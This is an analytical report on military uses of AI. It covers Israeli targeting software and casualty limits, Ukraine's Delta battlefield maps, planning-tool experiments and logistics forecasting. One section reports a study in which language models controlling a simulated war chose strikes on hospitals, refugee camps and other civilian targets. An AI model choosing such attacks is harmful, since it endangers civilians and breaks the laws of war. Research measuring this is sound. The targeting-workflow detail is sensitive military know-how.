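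The two accounts also describe different parts of the process. The officer spoke of investing 20 seconds per target "at this stage", according to the Guardian, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. An Israeli military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* listed five stages: intelligence work, planning, legal review, a commander's approval, and a further assessment if new information arrives. The source said that the interviewees in *NAZA* typically knew only the first stage. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* reports the film-makers' response that some interviewees took part in final authorisations.

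A 20-second check could therefore be followed by an hour of work. But that hour would protect a wrongly listed man only if someone used it to check again whether he was a member. Planners choosing a smaller bomb and lawyers weighing civilian harm against military advantage could work carefully and still be relying on a false identification. The military source said legal advisers review the intelligence as well as the plan, which would help if they often sent names back. The IDF does not seem to have published how often they do.

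Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), three defence scholars, draw on later reporting and think the account of seconds-long checks was probably wrong. They point instead to the commanders' rules of engagement, which set out whom forces may attack and under what conditions. A New York Times investigation of December 2024, based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, partly supports them. It traced a major loosening of those rules to the first day of the war. But it also reported that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because he was listed in Lavender, which implies that other units required more evidence.

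The IDF (2025) responded that it knew of no such cases, that they would break its rules, and that only three of the interviewees had made the claim. Three in a hundred is weak evidence that the practice was general, but the figure can't be used to estimate how common the practice was, because many of the other interviewees may never have worked with Lavender. Checks most likely varied between units, and perhaps between the first weeks and later ones. How often a listing alone led to a strike remains unknown.

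Judging by the officer's own figures, the volume of names was probably not the main reason the checks were so short. The officer reported doing dozens a day. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, and sixty checks of five minutes would take five hours. Other duties may have filled the day, but Abraham's sources gave a simpler explanation, that the army did not require more. The officers' testimony therefore fits the scholars' emphasis on rules better than it first appears. It is also a reason not to assume that officers simply trusted the machine too much. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) also cites experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel were more inclined to reject such software's advice than to over-rely on it.

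### Software and casualty limits

At 1 pm on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside southern Israel, the Israeli military issued an order widening the powers of mid-ranking officers. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted*, these officers could now approve attacks on many more kinds of target, including low-ranking fighters, even if an attack risked killing up to 20 civilians. Two of Abraham's sources also said that in the early weeks the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior operative.

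The IDF says this misrepresents its rules. It says a threshold for expected civilian deaths determines how senior the approving officer must be, and that officer must still judge whether the harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Fabian, in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, reports the army's October 2026 statement that its directives never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. The threshold worked as the IDF describes if officers often refused strikes that fell below it, but if they hardly ever refused, it was in effect permission to kill up to 20 civilians per strike. Refusal rates would help settle the matter, but the IDF does not seem to have released any.

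These limits would have mattered without any AI. A human analyst can put a junior fighter on a list, and the order of 7 October would still have allowed a strike on his home. Under strict limits, the software could have produced a long list, but commanders would have rejected most attacks on family homes. The two factors multiply each other. In an invented example, an army strikes 10 junior fighters a day and kills one civilian in every two strikes, or five civilians a day. Software that supplies ten times as many names raises the daily toll to 50. Looser limits that allow five civilian deaths per strike also raise it to 50. Together they raise it to 500. Most of the increase comes from the combination, so there is no good way to divide the blame between the software and the order.

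The software may also have affected which limits made sense to commanders. The army could make little use of a list of 37,000 mostly minor figures if its rules allowed strikes only on commanders, and permission to attack the lowest ranks would not have helped much if it could name only a few hundred of them. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay in +972, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the political demand came first. He cites a Yedioth Ahronoth newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets.

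That sequence is good evidence that the software did not create the demand for more strikes, but weaker evidence for Ben Daniel's further claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. Netanyahu reportedly replied to Halevi that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down, and air forces destroyed whole cities in the 1940s without target-suggestion software. Ben Daniel makes a narrower and more persuasive argument that a supply of individual nominations lets officers approve each strike as a separate lawful decision, without anyone having to justify the total. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, without separating fighters from civilians. No public record shows which strikes began with a suggestion from the Gospel or a listing in Lavender.

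### Lebanon and Iran

A badly chosen target in Lebanon or Iran carries a more direct risk of escalation than one in Gaza, because it can provoke a state or a force with a large missile arsenal. In March 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the IDF had put its wartime AI infrastructure into full operation on both fronts. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *كيف تستغل إسرائيل الذكاء الاصطناعي في العدوان على إيران ولبنان؟*, an Arabic summary of that report, describes a shared store of video, text and audio that units across the army can search and build their own applications on. It also transcribes radio traffic and, in a role the army had not acknowledged before, handles attack plans and targets. A related system helps commanders, especially in the air force, plan and coordinate strikes. The IDF said it first used this system in the war with Iran in June 2025 and now uses it widely. The system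 seems to do much the same work as Fire Factory, though the relation between the two is unclear.

The Los Angeles Times article *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026) describes the case of Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old in Lebanon who acted as a liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of his village. In February, an Israeli officer telephoned him and asked whether he wanted to die alone or with the people around him. According to his family, he answered "Alone" and hung up. Israel acknowledged targeting him and said he was helping to rebuild Hezbollah's military infrastructure. His family said he was a former fighter who now did administrative work.

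The newspaper attributes Turmus's selection to an algorithm that combines phone data, camera footage, drone video and social media. Its evidence for how this worked comes from an anonymous AI specialist who had worked with defence firms and explained what the drones and phone-tracking devices could have collected. This makes the account plausible, but Israel confirmed only that it targeted Turmus, not how it chose him. Even a perfect match between his phone and his face would not have settled whether a man in his position was a lawful target, which his family and the IDF disagree about.

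The largest published number may not be a count of targets. An executive of the Israeli defence company Elbit showed a slide at a London conference crediting the army's digital command system, Tzayad, with 850,000 "real-time intel targets" on all fronts between October 2023 and the end of 2025. *850,000 Marked*, published by Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, quotes a former Pentagon targeting adviser, Wes Bryant, who said there was "no way" to assess 1,000 targets a day properly for civilian harm. Elbit later said the figure counted processed operational data, not actual enemy targets or strikes. If so, an entry could be just a vehicle that a sensor had detected. Israeli officials and companies have used "target" for a sensor detection, a software suggestion and a site that a commander has approved, so Kochavi's figure of 100 a day is also hard to interpret.

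## Ukraine's shared digital maps of the battlefield

Delta, Ukraine's best-known military software, began as a way to share targets without relaying them by radio. In 2014 a volunteer group called Aerorozvidka was flying reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed separatists in the east of the country. The drones found targets, but the coordinates reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the targets had often gone by the time the guns could fire. According to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report by Méheut and Konovalova (2026), the volunteers therefore built a digital map on which soldiers could mark targets for one another.

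The army mostly kept using paper maps and radios until Russian columns drove towards Kyiv in 2022. Staff in the capital then used Delta to combine military intelligence with tips from civilians who had seen tanks pass their houses, and Ukrainian troops attacked the Russian weak points shown on the map. The defence ministry took over the software in 2023 and formally adopted it in August 2024. A year later the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, ordered its use at every level of the armed forces.

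### Three programs with different jobs

Delta's shared map of the battlefield shows Ukrainian and Russian positions in layers. Each enemy object comes with a type, an image and details of its source, so a viewer can contact the soldier who reported it. Kateryna Bondar's late-2024 CSIS paper, *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, describes eight centres along the front where staff combine reports from drones, satellites, cameras and reconnaissance units. Developers have added other tools, including secure chat, live video and a timetable for drone flights that helps crews avoid jamming each other.

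Kropyva is a tablet app that gives artillery crews a calculator and a map that works offline. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, summarising a May 2025 report by the Ukrainian security expert Kateryna Aniskina, says it has hundreds of thousands of users, compared with tens of thousands for Delta. Its weakness is that neighbouring battalions can't use it to share data with each other.

GIS Arta matches targets to artillery. New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) attributes the nickname to the way batteries mark themselves as available, as taxi drivers do, and the program highlights the batteries within range when a user selects a target. The program also accounts for ammunition, so it might assign a mortar team to fire on infantry in the open and a howitzer to fire on a vehicle.

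In practice, the roles of Delta and Kropyva overlap. Delta has gained its own matching tool, called Target Hub, and soldiers can copy targets from Delta into Kropyva, although CSIS found that the two systems were not fully integrated.

### From a drone sighting to artillery fire

Suppose a drone crew films a Russian howitzer at the edge of a wood. The video reaches Delta over a satellite internet link, and officers in a command post watch it beside other feeds. One of them notices the gun, or detection software draws a coloured frame around it. A duty officer enters the coordinates, and a marker appears on the maps of all nearby units.

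A commander then checks Target Hub or GIS Arta for available units, chooses one and sends it the order to fire. The battery enters the target into Kropyva, which calculates how to aim the gun. After the first shell lands, the drone crew reports how far it missed, and the gunners adjust their aim. An officer records the result beside the target's marker so that the next unit doesn't waste shells on a howitzer that has already been destroyed.

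The same marker can also lead to a drone attack instead of shelling. Méheut and Konovalova watched a duty officer log a Russian soldier running along a tree line. Three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, and the officer passed the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

In this sequence, only the coloured frame requires machine learning. Sharing a marker takes a database and a connection. Kropyva does ballistic calculations that gunners did with printed tables long before they had tablets. Matching guns to targets is less clear-cut, but a program can do it with fixed rules about range, ammunition and availability. New America's description of GIS Arta mentions an algorithm that weighs such factors, with no indication that the algorithm learns from data.

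### What Avengers detects

The defence ministry's main detection tool is Avengers, which scans video from drones and fixed cameras for Russian forces and equipment. CSIS reports that Avengers can handle thousands of streams at once, find vehicles hidden in forests and tell decoys from real targets, but it describes no test of these abilities. The ministry said in September 2024 that Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week. In October 2025, a headline in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's DELTA AI becomes a digital weapon* gave the time per detection as two seconds.

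Neither figure shows how many vehicles Avengers missed or how many of its alerts were false. At 12,000 a week, Avengers would find more than 600,000 pieces of equipment a year, so it almost certainly counts many vehicles several times. The speed matters less than the number of video streams, since a trained analyst might also spot a tank in two seconds. Delta carried more than 75,000 streams a day in mid-2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. An army would struggle to find enough people to watch them all.

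In late 2024, people still did most of the reporting. Troops were entering more than 600,000 enemy objects a month into Delta. Avengers' weekly figure comes to about 52,000 detections a month, so even if each had become a separate entry, the software would have supplied only about one in twelve. By June 2026, the total had risen to more than 8 million new objects a month. The ministry doesn't say how many came from software, and software's share may be much larger now.

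Delta also helped make better detection software possible by keeping its data and gathering video previously scattered among units. Ukraine has trained its detection tools on millions of hours of drone footage. The ministry's AI centre has since built SPECTR, a chatbot that answers questions using Delta and other software. In August 2026 commanders were still waiting to test it for planning attacks.

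### How much faster the guns fire

A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that the first artillery rounds now come three to five minutes after a unit reports an enemy position, compared with at least 20 minutes before. A Russian gun that fires and drives off within ten minutes would have escaped before, but might not now.

Other figures measure different intervals. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers "Uber" for strikes* reports the 8th Corps' claims about Target Hub. Cooper's *….and now something entirely different…* gives times for Kropyva, and Aniskina's report covers ARMOR, another firing calculator.

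| System | Interval | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Report of a position to first rounds fired | At least 20 minutes | 3–5 minutes | Officer quoted by Méheut and Konovalova |
| GIS Arta | Target acquired to fire mission | Not given | As little as 30–45 seconds | New America |
| Kropyva | Engaging an unplanned target, end points not given | About 3 minutes | 1 minute | Cooper |
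| ARMOR | Engaging a target, end points not given | About 30 minutes | 5–7 minutes | Ukraine's Arms Monitor |
| Target Hub | Sighting to order, including approval | Up to 3 days | Minutes | 8th Corps, quoted by Euromaidan Press |

The shortest times are too short to include a long-range shell's flight. RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine* calculates that a 155mm shell takes 75 seconds to reach a target 25 kilometres away, and treats three minutes as close to the physical limit for a whole targeting cycle. The Khartiia figure covers only the time until the gun fires, so at that range the shell would land four to six minutes after the target is reported.

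None of these is a controlled measurement. The officer didn't say what period he meant by "before", and the army has since acquired many more drones and better communications. The three-day wait in the 8th Corps was largely a wait for permission. A scout's unit wrote a target report, sent it up the chain of command and waited for a decision. Target Hub removed that paperwork, but a commander could also have removed much of it by letting junior officers approve strikes. *How Ukraine's War is Reshaping C4ISR for the Modern Battlefield* (Bondar, 2025) identifies that kind of delegation as one of the main reasons Ukrainian units could react quickly along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres.

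Still, shared data, quicker calculations and shorter approval chains explain both figures much better than AI detection does. The Khartiia interval begins when a unit reports a position, after any detection software has done its work, so faster detection can't account for the fall from 20 minutes to between three and five. New America published the GIS Arta figure in May 2023, more than a year before the ministry announced the Avengers count.

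AI may save time earlier in the process, by finding a howitzer that people would have missed or noticed an hour later. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign Crow said AI helped his side spot vehicles quickly in a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia. That is one participant's impression of a simulated battle, and none of the times in the table includes the search for targets.

### What the counts of hits measure

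The ministry's counts of successful strikes have grown quickly. In August 2025 Shmyhal said that forces using Delta were destroying more than 2,000 targets a day, the defence publisher Janes reported. Two months later he said that more than 130,000 people and objects had been killed, destroyed or damaged since the wider rollout, a quarter of them soldiers (Haladei, 2025, *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit*). The monthly number of confirmed drone strikes then rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June.

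Official bodies both produce and check these figures. *Defense forces have neutralized more than 260,000 Russian drones* (2026) reports that a fund under Ukraine's digital ministry verified the entries behind one such count. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*, describes a scheme that uses data from Delta to award drone units points for verified kills, which gives them a reason to log every success. This should make reporting more complete, but part of the rise could therefore come from units recording strikes they would once have left out.

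The totals are also hard to reconcile. If monthly strikes rose steadily from January to June, there were about 900,000 in the first half of 2026 alone. Yet the ministry also says in its statement that Delta collected 820,000 reports on engagement results over the past year. The two figures presumably measure different things, but the ministry doesn't explain the difference. UK Defence Journal (2026) likewise warns against treating Delta's count of downed drones as equivalent to the General Staff's.

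Even an accurate count wouldn't show how many strikes Ukraine would have made without Delta. A developer of GIS Arta was cautious about crediting his system after Ukrainian artillery destroyed a Russian force crossing the Siverskyi Donets river in May 2022. He told The Asia Business Daily, in *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, that GIS Arta held information on the crossing and that weapons had received suitable targets, but he couldn't say it was the only system involved.

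### How the maps fail

Delta depends on servers outside Ukraine, which Russian missiles can't easily reach. Units need an internet connection to use them, and near the front it often comes from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network. A US Space Force commander said that Russia had tried and failed to jam Starlink. Jamming has worked better against the drones themselves, including the satellite navigation that small quadcopters rely on. A drone that misjudges its own position can also report the wrong position for a howitzer it spots.

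Ukraine's reliance on Starlink is also a risk because SpaceX can cut off access. On 1 February 2026 the company blocked Starlink for Russian users in Ukraine, who had been fitting terminals to their drones, and the Institute for the Study of War judged that the cutoff was already hurting Russia's ability to attack Ukrainian supply lines. Ukraine would have far more to lose from a similar decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how Ukraine relied on private companies for intelligence software at the start of the invasion and then developed Delta as a government platform. Ukraine then owned the software but still depended on the satellites and foreign servers.

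Old reports are a more ordinary problem. A marker shows where a howitzer was when someone last saw it. If a lorry tows the gun away at 20 kilometres an hour, it could be five kilometres from the marker after 15 minutes. Delta never deletes data, which helps users follow a target over weeks, but they must check how old each report is. Two drone crews may also report the same gun from different angles, so the map shows two howitzers and two batteries may fire at them. Target Hub helps to stop several units from attacking one target, but only if someone has recognised that both markers show the same gun.

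Standard formats don't solve this. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Aniskina's report praises Delta for converting reports into a form that leaves no room for interpretation. But a mistaken entry looks as certain as a correct one, as it does on Maven's map.

A stolen account could expose many positions at once, and a spy with permission to add markers could mark false targets. Soldiers often use personal or donated phones, so Delta's developers added physical security keys, a protected area on each device and a way to erase that area remotely. Access also varies with the level of command. Software can also be compromised, as in early 2025, when a version of AlpineQuest, a hiking app that Russian troops used for maps, circulated with spyware that sent out their locations and files. According to Shephard Media's *Ukraine taps into its citizens for ISTAR information*, Delta's early promoters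 argued that exaggerated fear of sharing data was more dangerous than leaks. Their argument is reasonable given the time saved, but the time savings don't reflect the harm a serious breach could do.

The shared picture has gaps. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine's Military Is Going Digital* (October 2025) counted more than 550 types of unmanned system on the government-backed marketplace and found that many systems in use did not send data to Delta. Frag Out! Magazine calls the result an "army of many speeds" because units in constant combat have little time to retrain.

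### Russia's versions

Russia spent two decades on a plan for a single automated command system and still lacked a working version for frontline units. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their forces were 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in managing drones. That August, the defence ministry announced a new tactical map system, Svod, with field trials due in the autumn. Ukrainian soldiers have also described a Russian program called Astra-M that looks like Delta, but it is unclear how widely Russia will use it.

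The Russian system in widest use seems to be Glaz/Groza, which came from developers outside the government. A drone operator puts the crosshair on a target and clicks, and Glaz takes the coordinates from the drone's flight data. Groza shows the target on a map and calculates how to aim the guns. CSIS says this has cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes. As in Ukraine, none of these steps needs AI, because a person finds the target and the rest is positioning, ballistics and messaging. Both armies have thus made similar gains by connecting drones to guns, and both were already collecting the data when they began serious work on AI for their drone networks.

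Delta supports King's view that data and civilian programmers have changed how headquarters work. But if most of Delta's benefit comes from a shared map, it is weaker evidence for his thesis that armed forces use *AI* mainly for intelligence and targeting support. Bondar reports in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* that the most significant advances in Ukraine have been in autonomous systems, including drones that navigate without GPS.

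## AI in military planning and logistics

A shared map like Delta shows commanders where the enemy is, but their staffs still have to work out how to respond. Planning software proposes courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out which units go where, when and why. King counts planning among the main uses of military AI. Armed forces use software for narrow planning jobs, such as pairing weapons with targets in Maven or scheduling air strikes in Israel's Fire Factory, but tools that draft a whole plan still seem to be mostly prototypes and experiments.

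### From an order to a ranked list of plans

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) present a design for such a tool but do not test it. Two of them work for South Korea's defence ministry and its weapons research agency.

In one example, a battalion has to take a hill and a road. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and picks out the task, its purpose and any constraints, such as a river in the way. It also suggests tasks the order implies but doesn't state, such as securing the road so the battalion can reach the hill. Other software builds a terrain map from layers of high ground, rivers, roads and obstacles, then adds the weather. The ridges run across the line of attack, which helps the defenders, while the road runs along it and lets the battalion move.

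The tool then estimates where the enemy is. It starts from enemy doctrine, which might put command posts on high ground and artillery on the far slopes of hills, and fits that pattern to the terrain. Next it adds the units that drones and scouts have seen, and a generative model guesses where the others are. The map shows observed units in solid lines and guesses in dashed lines.

The tool uses all this and a list of the battalion's own forces to generate several plans. One might send everyone up the road and another a company around the ridge. A simulation runs each plan against the enemy's most likely plan and scores it on measures such as the chance of success and expected losses. The commander sees the scores with an explanation of each and chooses a plan.

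Simulations that test plans against only the enemy's most likely course of action can rank a worse plan first. In a hypothetical example, the enemy has a 70 per cent chance of staying on the ridges and a 30 per cent chance of counterattacking down the road. The road plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, while the ridge plan succeeds 75 and 65 per cent of the time. A simulation of only the first case would favour the road plan, but when both cases are weighted by their likelihood, the ridge plan succeeds 72 per cent of the time and the road plan 69 per cent.

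A mistake in the map of enemy positions is harder to notice. If the software puts an enemy company behind the wrong hill, it scores every plan against that wrong position, and generating more plans won't reveal the error. Park and colleagues accept that flawed battlefield analysis leads to flawed plans, which is one reason they want the software to show its reasoning.

The Pentagon wants similar functions for much larger operations. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the forces, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for a planning system called Thunderforge. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the system combines Scale's AI agents with Microsoft's language models and Lattice, a software platform from the weapons company Anduril. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) lists the intended uses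 as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and making strategic assessments. The Defense Innovation Unit did not disclose the contract's value, and no test results seem to have come out since.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three test events in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them tasks during a fight. For the second event, six companies and one Air Force team watched the battle managers work and had two weeks to build tools for them.

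| Event | Problem | With software | People alone | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Battle management decisions | Average decision time cut sevenfold | Not given | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2 | Matching weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Software "on par" with people |
| DASH 3 | Plans that combine air, sea, space, cyber and electronic warfare | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes | Best tool 97% workable, people 48% |

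The speed claims for DASH 2 vary because they measure different things. Comparing the total times, eight seconds and 16 minutes, gives a factor of 120. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divided the times by the number of plans and got a factor of 400. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, gave a factor of 16. His figure may include time that people spent working with the tools.

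Accounts of the plans' quality differ too. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, said the software was as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the software's plans wouldn't work. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Both statements can be true if the human plans often failed as well, which the DASH 3 result makes plausible.

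Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Henley also mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time and would have exceeded 90 per cent with one adjustment. If 70 per cent of 300 solutions were valid, 90 would be unworkable, and checking all 300 at a minute each would take an officer five hours. The software ranks its solutions, so the officer would read only the first few. The share of those first few that work matters more than the overall average, but the Air Force doesn't seem to have published that figure.

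In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan air strikes, reroute aircraft from a damaged base and protect a drifting Navy ship, among other problems. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans.

That comparison is between the best of several tools and the human teams as a whole. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores, and the best human team may have done much better than 48 per cent. The problems were also deliberately unfamiliar. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the participants, mostly trained in air operations, had one hour to solve problems that also involved other kinds of forces. They had to remember about 20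 pages of briefing material while the organisers kept them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software, which a headquarters might not have time to do in a war.

The simulation also couldn't fully model weather, so organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. DASH 3 was therefore a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of weather-related error the general described after DASH 2.

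The results are still good evidence that software can draft plans quickly when people have prepared the data well. Ohlund claimed little more than that. He said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan forces can carry out. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the outputs "80% solutions" that gave her a foundation to build on. The 97 per cent figure describes the software's own plans, so it doesn't measure their quality after revision by an officer like Nguyen.

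The Air Force has continued the series. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, reports that a June 2026 event brought together tools from earlier events. A Space Force officer led a joint crew at a September event, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Neither event seems to have produced a new public figure for the share of workable plans.

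Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the Air Force also plans to use its planning tools for both sides in war games. Eliahu Niewood, who is in charge of the service's studies and analysis, acknowledged that adversaries may think differently from Americans. If one tool writes both sides' plans, the simulated enemy may never try a move that the tool's developers overlooked, which would make the American plan look safer than it is.

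### Language models and civilian targets

A tactically valid plan can still be unlawful. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted an earlier experiment on whether language models escalate crises to test whether they would choose to attack civilians in a simulated air war. In each run, the same model controlled all six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose three actions per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

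Drinkall ran each of three models 30 times, with ten runs each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East:

| Model | Civilian targets struck per run | Runs with at least one such strike | Dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

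Llama and Gemini were the only two models with a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes. The region made no clear difference. Striking a dual-use target can be lawful, but it requires careful judgment about civilian harm.

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models chose targets with higher expected death tolls as the war went on. Each value is an average of three historical attacks, so the values are useful for comparing models but are poor predictions of real deaths.

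The models chose civilian targets much less often than random choice would have. Six countries each choosing up to three actions per turn over 14 turns make up to 252 choices per run. Random choice would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets per run, compared with Llama's 3.47. But even Llama's rate, about one choice in 70, led to at least one such strike in most runs. A planning tool that makes thousands of suggestions could have a low error rate and still regularly propose attacks that a lawyer would have to stop.

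The experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether officers would have done better or worse under the same rules. It also had no staff who could reject a suggestion. Drinkall notes that half the listed options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. He used general-purpose models, not military versions, and newer models have since replaced all three.

The benchmark's targets also had accurate labels, so a model that attacked a refugee camp chose an option that plainly named one. In a real headquarters, a planning tool might propose a strike on a shelter because the database lists it as a warehouse. The benchmark doesn't measure this kind of mistake, which a model could still make even if it never chose a labelled civilian target.

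### Forecasting repairs and supplies

People often name logistics as one of the main uses of military AI. It seems well suited to the technology because forces keep large records of repairs and deliveries, and they can check forecasts against later breakdowns and shortages. A bad forecast can ground an aircraft or leave a unit short of fuel, but it doesn't directly identify anyone as a target.

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and repair records to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it first. In a hypothetical fleet with 1,000 fuel pumps, 20 will fail next month. A model flags 60 pumps, including 15 of the 20. Mechanics who replace all 60 prevent 15 breakdowns but also remove 45 pumps that would not have failed that month, or three for each breakdown prevented. That may be worth the money for a helicopter but not for a lorry. Replacing all 60 also requires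 having that many spare pumps where the mechanics need them.

In the best-known audit of this work, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in December 2022 that the American services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance, although Pentagon policy had called for it since 2007. The services also didn't consistently measure its results, so they couldn't show how much it improved readiness or saved money. The audit is about four years old and offers little evidence about newer tools, but it is a reason to ask for measured results before counting a maintenance project as a success.

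Supply forecasting estimates what units will need and when, which is difficult because peacetime consumption is a poor guide to wartime consumption. In August 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit and several partners started the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool programme to forecast needs weeks ahead and compare ways of meeting them in a large war. Jamison (2026), in *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts*, reports that two companies won prototype contracts for it in February 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that technical specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and their supplies, prototyped dozens of apps alongside its staff during the Iran war.

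Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, was less positive in September 2026. Harper reports him saying that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at integrating its supply and logistics data, from early suppliers through procurement to the forces. He cited the Iran war, in which American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, and asked whether supply chains could support fighting like that for months or years. At the same rate, a 180-day war would involve about 62,000 targets. Software could forecast when each type of munition would run out, but only if it had current data on stocks, deliveries and factory output.

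Stanley oversees the software he praised, so his view of the tactical uses is not independent. His admission about logistics is more credible because it reflects badly on his department, although it also helps him argue for more work on the problem. Even if he is right about logistics, local tools may still be useful, since a squadron can predict engine failures without knowing what a distant supplier has in stock.

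Logistics is therefore a main use of American military AI by number of projects under way. The case is much weaker for systems that work across the department, because the official responsible for them says the data isn't yet connected.

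## How much time AI removes from targeting

Military officials justify most of these tools, from Maven to the planning software in the DASH experiments, on the grounds that they save time. The officials' best-known figures come from exercises and from the American war with Iran. Many of these figures are for "sensor-to-shooter time", which starts when a sensor detects a target and can end when an order reaches a weapon, when the weapon fires or when it hits.

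### Scarlet Dragon

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how soldiers in these exercises practise the whole process of finding possible targets, ruling out those they can't lawfully attack, ranking the rest, assigning them to firing units and firing. They begin with simulations and finish with live rounds against practice targets. Software developers work beside them and fix problems in cycles of about 90 days.

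In the first exercise, in December 2020, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images of the corps' own base for an inflatable tank standing in the open. The system sent the result to a Marine missile unit, which struck the tank. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes (over 12 hours), and that by August 2024 the corps could complete one in under a minute. Both figures come from Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander. He had taken up that post only in June (MeriTalk, 2024), so he presumably got the older figure from colleagues or records.

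Neither account of Cogbill's talk defines where a target pass starts and ends. The name suggests that it measures the time data takes to move between systems, which is only part of the kill chain. If so, much of the original 12 hours probably went to moving information between unconnected systems, and better networking could have removed that delay without AI.

Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is widely considered the most efficient in American history. The corps had about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff to draw on. But the study doesn't give the measure of performance, such as targets handled per hour. The 2003 staff also faced a real enemy across a whole country and used the sensors and networks of the time. At least 21 companies took part in the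 corps's work, and the figure of 20 covers the targeting cell, so it probably leaves out many of the engineers who built the software and helped soldiers use it.

Her evidence comes mainly from interviews with people involved in the project, whom she quotes without attribution. She also uses media reports, contracting announcements and one development exercise that her team watched in June 2023. Outsiders have had few other chances to check. The Army classified the main 2023 exercise, so DefenseScoop (2023) could not see the scenarios. It did report that aircraft dropped live bombs in North Carolina and California.

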